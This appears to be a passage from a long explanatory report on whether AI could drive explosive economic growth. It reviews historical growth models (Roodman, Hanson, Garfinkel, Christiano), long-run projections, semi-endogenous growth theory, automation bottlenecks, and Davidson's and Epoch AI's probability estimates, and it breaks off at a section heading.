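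### Von Foerster's date

In early October 2026, five weeks before von Foerster's doomsday, the world has a little over 8 billion people. The 1960 formula predicted 205 billion by the start of the year and well over a trillion by now.

For a few years after 1960, population grew faster than the formula predicted. Growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula predicted about 1.7%. By 2020 growth had fallen by half, whereas the formula predicted 14%. The equation had fitted nearly two thousand years of data, but within a few decades it was failing badly because people began having fewer children. Roodman sees this as a reason for anyone who tries to predict the human trajectory to be humble.

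Growth in total output has slowed less than population growth, partly because poor countries such as China have been catching up with rich ones. So the failure of the 1960 forecast doesn't rule out explosive growth in output, though it shows that a close fit over many centuries doesn't guarantee that the same forces will keep operating.

### Garfinkel's critique

The same doubt applies to the early part of the record. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined several historical data sets, including archaeological ones that he believed economists had not analysed before. He found very little support for the idea that growth had been accelerating along a hyperbola since the start of farming. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth explains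 the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola does.

He mainly objects that most of the early figures are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman's early population figures come from the same atlas as Kremer's. Its authors defended their methods by writing, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this only weakly confirms the figures, because the researchers copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

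Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who defended the idea of continuous acceleration in a long exchange with Garfinkel, agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are very noisy. He noted that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of 1 CE could remove the apparent speed-up at that point. Roodman's population figures confirm this:

| Population in 1 CE | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Annual growth, 1 to 1500 CE |
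|---|---|---|
| 168 million (Roodman's figure) | 0.037% | 0.064% |
| 252 million (1.5 times as many) | 0.041% | 0.037% |

Roodman adopts an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75% for 1 CE, and the second row is well within it. He checked how errors in the early data affect his results, but he moved all the early figures up or down together. This check shows that his date for the explosion is robust, but not that the acceleration before 1500 was real.

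Garfinkel also fitted an equation like Kremer's to population data only up to 1700. The exponent came out between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean steady exponential growth. He puts little weight on the result because the data are poor. Roodman replied that any exponent above zero still leads to infinity in finite time, so rejecting Kremer's exponent of 1 doesn't rule out an explosion. That is true, but most of the evidence for a positive exponent then has to come from the last three centuries.

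#### One curve or a few jumps

The remaining disagreement is about which explanation to prefer when the data are inconclusive. Christiano prefers continuous acceleration because it is simpler. A model with several separate eras has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also argues that growth visibly accelerated from 1500 onwards, the only period with decent data, and that a few exponential eras with sharp jumps between them fit that period very poorly.

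Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few centuries needn't look like a sharp jump. The figures after 1500 are also less reliable than they look. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Some of the growth after 1500 probably came from the one-off introduction of potatoes and maize from the Americas to Europe and Asia.

Garfinkel's positive case for separate eras is that foraging, farming and industrial economies work very differently. Foragers who keep moving can't accumulate much capital. Farmers could clear land, breed better crops and acquire draught animals, but they depended on plants and muscles for nearly all their energy. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Christiano objects that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all change together.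 Garfinkel thinks they did change within the same few centuries, though he admits that historians' explanations are never fully satisfying.

Archaeology might eventually help settle this. Researchers estimate past populations from counts of radiocarbon-dated remains. These estimates often show isolated bursts of growth in different regions, which some researchers attribute to the arrival of intensive farming. Christiano doubts that the counts track population well when people are also changing how they live and what they make. He adds that a noisy but continuous process would produce similar bursts. Garfinkel himself puts the chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this purpose at about one in three.

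Garfinkel and Christiano ended the exchange closer than their starting points suggest. Garfinkel considers the two stories at least comparably plausible in the absence of good data. Christiano still thinks further acceleration is the best single guess, but he doesn't trust the dates or probabilities from Roodman's model, and he sums up the historical evidence for an approaching takeoff as "maybe, maybe not". Roodman has said that growth may well accelerate in episodes, all of which may be in the past. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky judges the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth.

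### Hanson's growth phases

Treating history as a few separate eras doesn't necessarily lead to a less extreme forecast. Hanson's model of successive eras leads to a more extreme one than Roodman's model.

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BCE. He started with the simplest way to combine eras, adding up several quantities that each grow exponentially at their own rate. A slow-growing quantity can be the largest for a long time, but a faster one eventually overtakes it, and the total then grows faster. A sum of four such quantities fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But the hyperbola has far fewer adjustable numbers, so the comparison favors the sum.

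One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, didn't correspond to any obvious era. It seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore prefers a version with three terms, for hunting, farming and industry, in which he estimated from the data how gradually each gave way to the next. Farming replaced hunting quickly, which makes sense because they competed for land and labour. Industry has taken over slowly, perhaps because it and farming help each other.

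In this version, output doubles roughly 150 to 240 times as fast in each era as in the one before. (For hunting, the comparison is with the growth of animal brains.) If another era brings a similar speedup, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within the next century, with a doubling time of days rather than years.

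The timing is the weakest part of this forecast. Hanson assumed that the industrial era would last for as many doublings of output as an earlier era had. His preferred version put the end of the industrial era in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when he revised the paper in 2000. The four-term version gave 1963, 2032 or 2066, and its doubling times for the next era ranged from under three weeks to four years. Small changes in the model produce very different forecasts because there are so few past eras to learn from.

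Hanson's preferred model also predicts too much growth today. It gives industry a final doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 11.6% a year, and puts the halfway point of the transition in 2020. Growth in 2020 should have been between 5.5% and 6%, well above the actual rate. If the industrial era's true doubling time is closer to 20 years, industry grew only about 45 times as fast as farming. Another jump of that size would give a doubling time of about five months, which is much longer than two weeks but still short enough to put growth far beyond the explosive threshold.

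Roodman notes that if each new era keeps arriving sooner and growing faster, the series also reaches infinity. The two models differ more in how they explain the present. If growth comes in separate eras, long periods of steady growth are normal, so the past century's steady 2% is no evidence against another jump. But someone who accepts Garfinkel's single transition has no particular reason to expect another jump.

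### Projections from the last century alone

Most economists who make long-run projections don't use ancient data. For *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* (2019), Müller, Stock and Watson used income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They wanted to help researchers estimate the future costs of climate change, which depend on how rich people will be a century or more from now.

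They first removed fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, such as booms and recessions. They split each country's income into a global trend, which closely follows the average of the rich countries, and the country's distance from that trend. The growth rate of the global trend can drift for decades but tends to return to a long-run average. Countries also tend to move back towards a typical position relative to the trend, though for many this takes centuries. The economists then simulated the next hundred years many times.

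In the median simulation, world income per person grows by 2.0% a year, a sevenfold increase over the century. Two-thirds of the simulations fall between 1.1% and 3.0% a year, or a threefold to nineteenfold increase. Using only data since 1950 gives similar results.

To test the method, Müller and colleagues made forecasts using only the data available in 1977, 1987 and 1997. The 1977 forecasts were too optimistic, with about half the countries ending up in the bottom quarter of their predicted ranges. The later forecasts did reasonably well. The longest test covered 40 years, so these tests offer limited support for a 100-year forecast.

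Even the wide range of 1.1% to 3.0% depends partly on the economists' initial assumption about how much the long-run growth rate is likely to vary, which their data barely changed. When they allowed for more variation, the median forecast fell and the range widened. Growth in their model always tends back towards an average, so explosive growth has practically no chance of occurring. Roodman's model has the opposite bias, because economic output in it must either explode or decay.

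Official projections usually build up growth from its sources instead. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, did this in an older working paper, *Long‑Run GDP Growth Framework and Scenarios for the World Economy*, which bases its projections on productivity, education and the size of the workforce. It projects that world output will grow by about 3¾% a year between 2005 and 2050, which would make the economy about five times as large. According to the paper, this result is sensitive to its assumptions about productivity and population. Recent world growth has been slightly below that average, a much smaller miss than that of Roodman's curve, though we should expect a projection close to recent growth to do better over a short period.

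### Why the starting date matters

These forecasts differ largely because their authors began at different points in history:

| Data begin | Model | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million BCE | Hanson's preferred version | A jump to doubling every few weeks, possibly within a century |
| 1 million BCE | Roodman | Infinite output, median year 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | Roodman | Infinite output, median year 2047 |
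| 1900 | Müller and colleagues | Income per person grows by 2.0% a year for a century |
| 1950 | Müller and colleagues | About the same |

Starting the data a million years ago instead of twelve thousand moves Roodman's date by only six years. It matters more whether the data include the long period of slow growth before industry. In Roodman's series, output grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820 and by 3.7% a year between 1960 and 2019. A model fitted to both periods has to reproduce a large acceleration, and if it does so with a single equation, it projects that acceleration into the future. Growth in output per person at the frontier, however, has stayed close to 2% a year since 1900, so a model fitted only to that period has no acceleration to reproduce.

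A longer record improves a forecast only if the same causes have been at work throughout. Forecasters who start in 10,000 BCE assume that whatever made growth speed up in the past still operates today, while those who start in 1900 assume that it has stopped. To choose between these assumptions, we need to know why growth accelerated, and we can't learn that from output figures alone.

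## Growth theory: what makes growth explode, hold steady or fade

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that one mechanism explains both why growth accelerated for so long and why it then held steady, and that AI could set off another acceleration. The mechanism depends on which inputs to production are accumulable, meaning that people can increase them by investing output. Machines are accumulable because a richer economy can build more of them, but land is not.

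### Solow's model

In the growth model that Solow made standard, an economy produces output from labour, capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and technology, the knowledge of how to use them. A simple version is

output = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

where *A* is technology, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. Economists usually set it equal to capital's share of income, which is about 40%.

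Investing in capital raises output, which allows more investment, but this feedback is too weak to sustain growth. With α at 0.4, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 32%. Twice as many machines also wear out each year, so eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines.

Long-run growth therefore has to come from labour and technology, which grow at assumed rates in the model. If technology improves by 1.2% a year, output per person eventually grows by 1.2% / (1 − 0.4), or 2%, because better technology also raises output, some of which is invested in more capital. Roodman compares technology in this model to a dragging anchor, which limits a ship's speed without stopping it. Solow left the causes of technical progress for later research. But a fixed rate of progress implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how much it invents,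 which is hard to believe, since richer societies spend more on research.

### Investing in technology

Roodman shows with a small example what changes when people invest output in technology too. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. With twice the workers, equipment and skills, it can do everything it did before twice over, which doubles output. Technology that is twice as good doubles output again, to four units a year.

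With four times the output, the economy can invest four times as much in the next generation. Nothing wears out in this example, so each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Both inputs have tripled, so output rises by a factor of 3 × 3, from 4 to 36.

Another generation would take output to 1,764. It grows far more slowly if the economy invests by the same rule but can't increase every input:

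| Generation | Only capital grows (α = 0.4) | Labour, capital and skills grow | Technology grows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 1.6 | 4 | 36 |
| Third | 1.9 | 8 | 1,764 |

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Anton Korinek gives the general rule that growth depends on how much output rises when the accumulable inputs double. If output less than doubles, growth fades unless something outside the model sustains it. If output exactly doubles, growth is exponential. If output more than doubles, growth accelerates. As in Kremer's model, technology makes the third case possible because any number of people can use an idea at once.

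### Roodman's crash

Roodman also simulated this kind of economy in 100 million steps of ten minutes each, or about 1,900 years. He started it with plenty of people but primitive technology and little capital. The population falls at first, because the economy can't support everyone, and after about 500 years hardly anything is changing. Output eventually starts to rise noticeably and becomes infinite within a few centuries.

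He then added natural resources, defined broadly to include all the oil in the ground, not just proved reserves. Sunlight slowly replenishes them, and production uses them up. While the economy is small, resources become more plentiful, which brings the explosion forward by a thousand years. But once growth takes off, the economy depletes resources so fast that output crashes.

Roodman uses this run to show that a model can reproduce thousands of years of acceleration without predicting infinite output. The fact that simpler models do predict infinite output is therefore no reason to dismiss accelerating growth altogether. The run isn't a forecast, since real people might respond by switching to cleaner energy.

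### When ideas get harder to find

In the 1, 4, 36 example, technology stays equally easy to improve, but in reality each improvement seems to take more research than the one before. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years, while output per person has grown only at a constant rate.

Charles Jones, who later wrote about recipes and growth, built this into what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model in 1995. In a common version,

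growth rate of *A* is proportional to *I*^λ / *A*^φ

where *I* is the amount of research. The exponent λ measures how much faster technology improves when people do more research. If λ is 1, twice the research gives twice the growth rate. If it is lower, extra researchers add less, for example because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly further progress gets harder as technology improves.

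Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that puts λ/φ at about 0.32 for the American economy. This means that once technology is twice as good, keeping it improving at the same percentage rate takes nearly nine times as much research (2^(1/0.32)). (Davidson writes the equation differently, and his φ of −2 corresponds to a φ of about 3 here.)

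For technology to grow steadily, research has to grow just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of making advances. Technology then grows 0.32 times as fast as research. In Solow's model, 2% growth comes from technology growing by 1.2% a year. Research therefore has to grow by 3.75% a year, or fortyfold in a century. If the population grows more slowly than that, a growing share of people have to become researchers, which can't continue forever.

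### One mechanism, three outcomes

This equation can produce accelerating growth, steady growth or stagnation, depending on what happens to the number of people doing research.

By Davidson's account, labour was accumulable until about 1880, and the feedback between population and ideas made growth accelerate even though ideas were getting harder to find. That feedback ended when birth rates in developed countries fell while incomes rose.

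Jones published a model in 2001 that covers both the acceleration of growth and the steady growth that followed. Davidson's report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, whose current web edition is published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), explains how it works. As in Kremer's fuller model, people eventually have fewer children as they get richer, so population growth slows. In the long run it settles at a constant rate, which makes economic growth steady. But Jones assumes that constant rate, so his model explains the acceleration better than it explains the steady growth.

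The same equation, with λ/φ at 0.32, can be used to calculate how technology will change in the future as research grows or shrinks. The last two rows assume that λ is 1 and that technology starts out growing by 1.2% a year.

| Change in research | What happens to technology |
|---|---|
| Grows by 3.75% a year | Grows by 1.2% a year |
| Grows by 1% a year | Growth falls to 0.32% a year |
| Stays constant | Growth halves in 27 years and falls to 0.25% a year after a century |
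| Shrinks by 1% a year | Never gets more than 65% better than today |

In the second row, output per person would grow by only about 0.5% a year. In the last row, it would level off at roughly 2.3 times today's level, if capital kept pace with output, while total output shrank along with the population. Jones has warned that falling birth rates could end growth in this way. The United Nations projects that population growth will slow greatly this century, so Davidson expects economic growth to slow too unless AI or something else makes up for the shortfall in researchers.

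Some evidence counts against this account. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, as Roodman points out, yet output per person kept growing at much the same rate. That doesn't refute the theory, because the number of researchers can grow faster than the population and countries use one another's inventions. But the theory still has to explain why a changing mix of these factors produced such steady growth.

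#### Is steady growth a coincidence?

Other models of invention need an even more exact balance to produce steady growth. If φ is exactly 0 in the equation above, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. If φ is slightly higher, growth fades, and if it is slightly lower, technology becomes infinite in a finite time. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and Davidson found that many models of steady growth contain one. Semi-endogenous models also have one, in a sense, because their growth is steady only if population or research grows at a constant rate.

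Davidson looked at one model that avoids the problem, published by Pietro Peretto in 2020. In it, research alone would make growth accelerate, but new companies keep entering the market and spreading research spending more thinly, at just the rate that keeps growth steady. The model implies that the number of companies should grow faster than the population, but many markets have become more concentrated. It also implies that banning new companies would make output infinite.

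He concludes that the past century's steady growth may well be temporary, though he doesn't rule out some balancing force that economists haven't identified. Korinek is less troubled by knife-edges. He says any theory that makes predictions has to restrict what can happen, and Newton's physics does so very strictly. He judges a restriction by whether it is plausible and fits the evidence.

### How AI could restart the feedback

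Davidson imagines a company announcing robots that can do any job a person can do, for less money. Labour would then consist of people plus robots, and people could invest output in building more robots. More output could again lead to more labour, as it did before birth rates fell.

Erdil and Besiroglu work out when this would make growth accelerate. They write output as

output = *A* × *K*^β

where *K* now includes AI workers as well as ordinary capital. The exponent β measures how output responds to more of these inputs. If β is 1, doubling them doubles output. If β is lower, doubling them adds less, for example because land is limited.

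Suppose investment makes both *K* and research grow by 10% a year. Technology then grows by 3.2%, using the estimate of 0.32. With β at 1, output grows by 3.2% + 10%, or 13.2%. Output is growing faster than the investment that produced it, so investment can speed up, which makes output grow faster still. In general, growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

With λ/φ at 0.32, β has to be above 0.68. β would meet this condition even if doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output by only 61%.

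The same condition suggests that automating research alone isn't enough:

| What AI can do | λ/φ | β | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research, but people still needed in production | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.72 | Growth may rise for a time, then fades |
| All research and production | 0.32 | 1 | 1.32 | Growth accelerates |

The first row uses capital's present share of income for β. Davidson also finds that, under reasonable estimates, automating both research and production would make growth accelerate, but automating only one might not. The 0.32 figure is an average for the whole economy, and progress may be easier to sustain in some fields. If better technology in one field directly makes its automated researchers more productive, progress there can accelerate on its own when λ/φ is above 1.

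#### How complete does automation have to be?

AI wouldn't need to do everything for growth to accelerate. Davidson calculates that if capital's share is the same in research and production, the threshold for accelerating growth is a capital share of 75%. That share has risen by only about 5% in the past 20 years, so on the present trend it would not reach 75% soon.

He gives this threshold limited weight because it depends on an assumption about how easily machines can replace people, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the number of workers stays the same and capital has the same weight of 0.4 as before. If the elasticity is one half, even an infinite number of machines would raise output by no more than 67%. If it is 2, a hundred times as many machines would raise output 21-fold. Output has a ceiling only when the elasticity is below 1. AI that pushed it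 above 1 in both research and production would probably lead to explosive growth in Davidson's models, although people might still be useful for many things.

But full automation doesn't produce explosive growth in every model. A cautious model in Coefficient Giving's edition assumes a rate at which technology improves machines. In it, land also limits production, so doubling both capital and labour raises output by only 87%. If machines improve by 2% a year, full automation raises economic growth from 1.3% to 18%. That would transform the world but is below the 30% threshold. Hanson reached a higher figure in 2001 by assuming that computers' productivity would double every two years. In his model, automating all labour raises growth from 4.3% to 45% a year.

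### The $15,000 AI worker

The condition for accelerating growth doesn't determine how soon growth would reach 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu make a second argument that is relevant to the timing. Even if technology doesn't improve at all, the economy can grow fast by making more AI workers, provided they are cheap enough.

They give labour a weight of 0.7 in production and capital a weight of 0.3, and use American figures for the workforce (165 million people) and the capital stock ($70 trillion). Growth is above 30% a year if

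cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest, and an AI worker is a system that does as much work as an average person.

To estimate the cost, they assume that AI software will be as efficient as the human brain. They use Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second, or 3×10^22 a year. When they wrote, a dollar's worth of computer hardware could perform about 2×10^18 calculations a year, so matching one brain would take about $15,000 of hardware. With that cost in the formula, *s*^(10/7) must be at least 0.1, so *s* must be at least 20%. Western countries have saved about that much, and several East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

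The calculation is cautious in assuming that technology won't improve and hardware prices won't fall. Delays of a few years between investing and getting more AI workers lower the growth rate only slightly. But the result is very sensitive to the cost per worker. At $45,000 a worker, the economy would have to save 43% of its output, and at $150,000 it would have to save all of it. If the estimate for the brain were ten times too low, or AI software were a tenth as efficient as the brain, 30% growth would therefore be impossible by this route. The $15,000 also covers only computing, and many jobs would need a robot body too.

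### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson gives these rough probabilities for the growth of world output per person over the rest of the century:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | About 30% |
| Above 5% a year for more than 20 years, but never explosive | About 8% |
| Average growth of 1.5–5% a year | About 25% |
| Average growth below 1.5% a year | About 40% |

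His probabilities add up to slightly more than 100% because he rounded them. He considers very slow growth the most likely outcome. The figures come from an appendix, while the report's main conclusion is only that explosive growth has a probability of more than 10%.

He reached the 30% by multiplying several estimates. He thinks there is about a 45% chance that AI will be able to do any remote job as well as a top human worker by 2080, which leaves time for growth to speed up before 2100. He assumes that such AI would soon lead to capable robots. If it arrives, he thinks there is an 80% chance that it would tend to cause explosive growth, mainly because he is confident in models where growth comes from new ideas. He allows a 25% chance that an unexpected obstacle would prevent this growth. That makes the chance of explosive growth 60% if the AI is developed in time (80% × 75%), and the chance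 that the AI both arrives in time and causes explosive growth 27% (60% × 45%). A small chance of explosive growth from other causes brings the total close to 30%.

Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30% as conditional on advanced AI being developed, but in Davidson's report 30% is the overall probability, and the conditional probability is about 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

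Davidson says his numbers aren't robust and that on another day he might have chosen anything from 15% to 60%. His estimate for the arrival of AI gives 70% of the weight to Cotra's forecast, so his 30% isn't independent economic evidence that her forecast is right, and the economics mainly supports the 60%.

Economists who make long-run forecasts are far more sceptical. In a 2018 survey that Davidson discusses, they expected world output per person to grow by about 2.1% a year until 2100, and none gave a 10% or higher chance to average growth above 6%. Davidson considers this the best evidence from conventional forecasting against explosive growth. But the survey had no questions about explosive growth and didn't mention AI, and the participants rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10.

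### What the reviewers disputed

Korinek agrees that accelerating growth is possible, but he questions whether GDP would show it. GDP counts what people consume and what they invest in. If AI systems used most of the economy's energy and computing for their own purposes, much of that would count as intermediate goods, which GDP excludes. He imagines an AI island that doubles its output every year and a human island that sells it oil and buys a few excellent services in return. The human island's GDP rises only modestly, because those services are a small part of what people buy and energy keeps getting more expensive. Korinek considers something like this one of the most likely outcomes. If he is right, transformative AI could arrive without explosive growth in GWP.

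He also doubts that one mechanism explains the whole historical record. Growth may have accelerated for several unrelated reasons, and he thinks the way economies grow changed fundamentally at the start of the Industrial Revolution. If so, the fall in birth rates may not be what stopped growth from accelerating, and the past gives less support to the idea that AI would restart the acceleration. Davidson accepts that his models may leave out important causes of growth, but he replies in the report that someone who distrusts all the models should be unsure about the future and has no good reason to rule out explosive growth.

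Davidson acknowledges that two other reviewers give explosive growth much lower probabilities than he does. One objects to treating the rise from 0.3% to 3% as a precedent for a rise to 30%. The tenfold ratio depends on how slow growth was in the distant past, which nobody knows precisely, whereas growth has only ever risen by about 3 percentage points. At 30% a year, the economy would be about 700 times as large after 25 years. Davidson answers that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth. This is a fair reply to the claim that 30% growth is impossible, but it doesn't show that such growth is likely.

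The other reviewer sees about a 20% chance of explosive productivity growth but almost no chance of explosive output growth, because people would use much of the gain to work less. That argument is weaker if AI systems do most of the work, since output would then depend much less on how many hours people choose to work. Both reviewers also expect the tasks that AI can't speed up to hold back the rest of the economy, but the calculations above don't show by how much.

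## Bottlenecks, and AI's measured effect on growth so far

A few tasks that AI can't speed up could hold back the rest of the economy. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it ever did, while factories need less and less labour to make the same goods. As manufactured goods get cheaper, spending shifts towards whatever hasn't improved, and overall growth slows. This happened in the example economy of computing and meals in the section on economic value.

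Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in 2017. In their model, growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly every task, because the remaining tasks are essential. Growth can become explosive if AI takes over every task in production and research.

### When AI does 90% of the work

Imagine an economy with ten equally important tasks and one worker on each. How far output rises when AI takes over nine of them depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is one half, output is

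output = 10 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*₁₀)

where each *x* is the amount of one task that gets done. At the start every *x* is 1, so output is 1. When AI makes nine of the tasks nearly free, nine of the fractions shrink to almost nothing, and output rises to 10. Better AI can't raise it further while one person does the tenth task. But if the nine displaced workers all move to that task, *x*₁₀ rises to 10 and output to 100.

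| Elasticity of substitution | Output if workers stay put | Output if all workers move to the remaining task | Longest transition that still averages 30% growth, if workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 10 | 9 years |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 13 years |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 18 years |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 35 years |

The gain is limited in every row, but it can still be enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu use the 100-fold case to argue that explosive growth doesn't require full automation, though the growth would be temporary. After the transition, output could grow only as fast as people got better at the tenth task.

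They consider this their weakest argument, partly because nobody knows what share of tasks AI will leave to people. The argument also assumes an almost unlimited supply of AI labour. If AI added only nine times as much work on each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

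The elasticity is uncertain too. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for the United States, but these measure how easily capital replaces labour, not how easily one task replaces another. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 for tasks in *Past Automation and Future A.I*.

### How much weak links slow growth

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output weak links. The ten tasks in the example were equally important, but in a real economy the gain depends on how much people spend on the tasks AI takes over. Software makes up about 2% of American output. If the elasticity is one half, infinite productivity in everything software now does would raise output by only 2%.

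They also suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between cognitive and other work, total output rises by less than 20% if the displaced workers stay idle. If those workers could all do the remaining work equally well, the gain would be nearly 80%, but an office worker can't quickly become an electrician.

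There is some historical evidence for weak links. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Yet total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by only 1.2% a year over that period. They estimate that without further automation after 1950, at least 87% of this growth would have been lost. Moving tasks to machines raised growth because machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

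These results rely on what the paper calls a "heroic measurement". Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated and when. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

They then simulate the future with a model in which automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

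Those figures come from a preliminary version dated 29 March 2026, and other versions give quite different ones. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes an earlier draft in which output would be 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. By July, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) was citing a fastest scenario with 13% growth in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then because of faster automation. The model can show how growth depends on the pace of automation, but we can't infer from seventy years of data how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks.

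Charles Jones makes the same case for a wider audience in his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He writes that computers can invert a matrix instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era but, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

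### The objections in Epoch AI's review

In a 2023 review for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and estimate how likely each is to prevent it. They use "unlikely" for a probability of 10–33% and "very unlikely" for 1–10%.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The gains are too large for restrictions to hold worldwide for decades | Unlikely |
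| Land, energy or capital will run short | There is room for output to grow about a hundredfold first | Unlikely |
| Automation will be slow | The last tasks are worth the most, so growth speeds up near the end | Unlikely |
| AI will be too unreliable to use unsupervised | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Past errors in GDP have been small | Unlikely |
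| Research will get harder than expected | Adding cheap AI workers could be enough | Very unlikely |
| People will prefer human-made goods | Such goods are too small a part of spending | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits output | The limits are too far away to matter this century | Very unlikely |

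**Regulation.** Training advanced AI takes large data centres, which governments can find and control. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result, so controls would have to get stricter over time. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, then gave up in the 1840s after decades of smuggling. That example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology at home, for example by requiring a human doctor to approve every treatment. More recently, local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

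**Land and energy.** Only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land is built up, and energy use is even further below the limit set by sunlight. Output could therefore grow about a hundredfold even if each unit kept needing as much land and energy as it does now. That is enough for nearly 18 years of 30% growth. Factories and power plants also take time to build, but China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with single years near 15%.

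The two researchers also use an outside view to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. The growth rate has risen about thirtyfold since the farming era began, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, has appeared since then. From this they calculate a 40% chance that another will appear before the growth rate rises another tenfold. They settle on a lower figure because they can't identify a bottleneck that would limit growth soon enough. Because the 40% estimate is based on a single past bottleneck, it is weak evidence for or against a new one.

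**Delays.** Explosive growth depends on how quickly automation happens. A 10,000-fold rise in output averages only 12% a year if spread over 80 years, but 30% a year over 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think full automation could plausibly take at most 30 to 40 years once AI has begun to affect growth noticeably, so growth in their slowest plausible case is close to the boundary for explosive growth.

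**Preference for human-made goods.** People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. If such preferences reserve a quarter of all tasks for people and the elasticity is one third, output can rise eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu round this up to tenfold and say it would be explosive if it happened in less than a decade. An eightfold rise over ten years averages 23% a year, so it would have to happen within eight years to be explosive. When they discuss unreliable AI, they use the same share and elasticity to illustrate how explosive growth might well not happen. The gain is the same in both cases, and whether growth is explosive depends on how quickly that gain arrives.

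#### Do the ratings add up to even odds?

If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocked an explosion would be between 9% and 57%, depending on where in each range the true probabilities lie. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they aren't independent. For instance, if AI is very good at solving problems, it will help to get around several bottlenecks at once. This makes it more likely that all the objections fail together, so even odds are defensible. But Erdil and Besiroglu chose those odds by judgment, without calculating how strongly the objections are connected.

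The paper is also unclear about what its odds refer to. The introduction gives about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. The discussion gives the same odds of explosive growth, but conditional on nearly complete automation. Both can be right only if such automation is almost certain or if "about even" covers a wide range. The paper defines "about as likely as not" as 33% to 66%, and it calls a conditional probability below 20% unreasonably low.

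### Has growth already peaked?

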